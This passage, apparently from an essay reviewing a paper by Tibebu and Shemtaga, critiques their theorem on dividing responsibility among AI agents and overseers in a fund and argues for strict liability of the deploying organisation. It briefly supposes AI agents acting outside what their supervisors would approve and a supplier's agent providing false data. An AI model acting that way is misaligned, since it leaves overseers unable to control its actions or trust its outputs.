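The second step of the proof, which infers that members must give the outcome a low probability because they have little information about it, doesn't work. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can still be 90 per cent confident of sunshine in a place where nine days in ten are sunny. Tibebu and Shemtaga include the outcome's base rate in a related bound in the appendix, but leave it out of the main result. If half of the fund's valuations contain an error, each of the three members could give an error a probability of about 0.5. Their shares could then add up to 1.5, which is more than enough.

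Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a careless driver has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing on a trip, and crashes. By the foreseeability condition, the driver can bear at most 0.1 per cent of the responsibility, even though no AI or loop is involved. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, because a careful person would have recognised the danger even though a crash was unlikely. The condition unreasonably limits blame to the probability of harm. Rare outcomes also undermine the paper's claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold, since that claim assumes the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

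The threshold also has odd consequences. With a compound autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three fails the test and a loop of ten passes, because ten small shares can add up to 1, though in practice it would be harder to establish who was responsible among ten. A loop of three exceeds the threshold only if each of its AI agents acts outside what its supervisor would approve more than two thirds of the time, and few funds would keep such agents. Finally, the conditions allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility, but an AI agent can't pay compensation or suffer a penalty.

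Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They note that this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself, so the theorem is not a reliable way to decide how much autonomy is too much. Its informal point is still sound. A loop can produce an outcome that no member foresaw fully enough to deserve all the blame.

### Liability without fault

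A fund in that position has to give up one of the conditions. Dropping non-vacuity would not help, because the proof doesn't use it. Weakening completeness so that only 80 per cent of the responsibility must be assigned raises the threshold for a loop of three from 0.67 to 0.73, but someone harmed by the fund's advice might then recover only 80 per cent of the loss. Dropping attributability would let the fund blame an overseer who had no influence on the outcome.

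Giving up foreseeability looks more reasonable, at least for deciding who pays. The law could make the organisation that deploys the agents liable for the harm they cause, regardless of fault. This arguably keeps attributability, because the fund decided to set up the loop. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, only the loop's members cause the outcome because the model takes the loop as given.

The fund can also foresee the general risk of errors better than anyone can foresee a particular one. If 1 per cent of its reports contain a harmful error and it issues 500 a year, the chance of at least one such error in a year is 99.3 per cent. If each error costs clients $20,000, the expected cost is $200 per report. A check that costs $50 per report and halves the error rate would save clients $100 per report. Making the fund liable for clients' losses would give it a financial reason to pay for the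 check, which it might otherwise skip to save $50.

Under such a rule, the fund would sometimes pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might lead it to avoid useful agents. Liability also determines only who compensates the client. The fund would still have to find out what went wrong, and it shouldn't discipline the analyst for an error that nobody in that position could have caught.

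The rule would work differently in each of Reid and colleagues' tiers. When the fund governs every agent, it pays for the harm and can correct the cause. Under a shared agreement, it could compensate the client and then use the signed log to recover the money from a supplier whose agent provided false data. In an open environment, the fund may be unable to find a supplier and would then bear the whole loss, which gives it a good reason to limit what its agents can do there.
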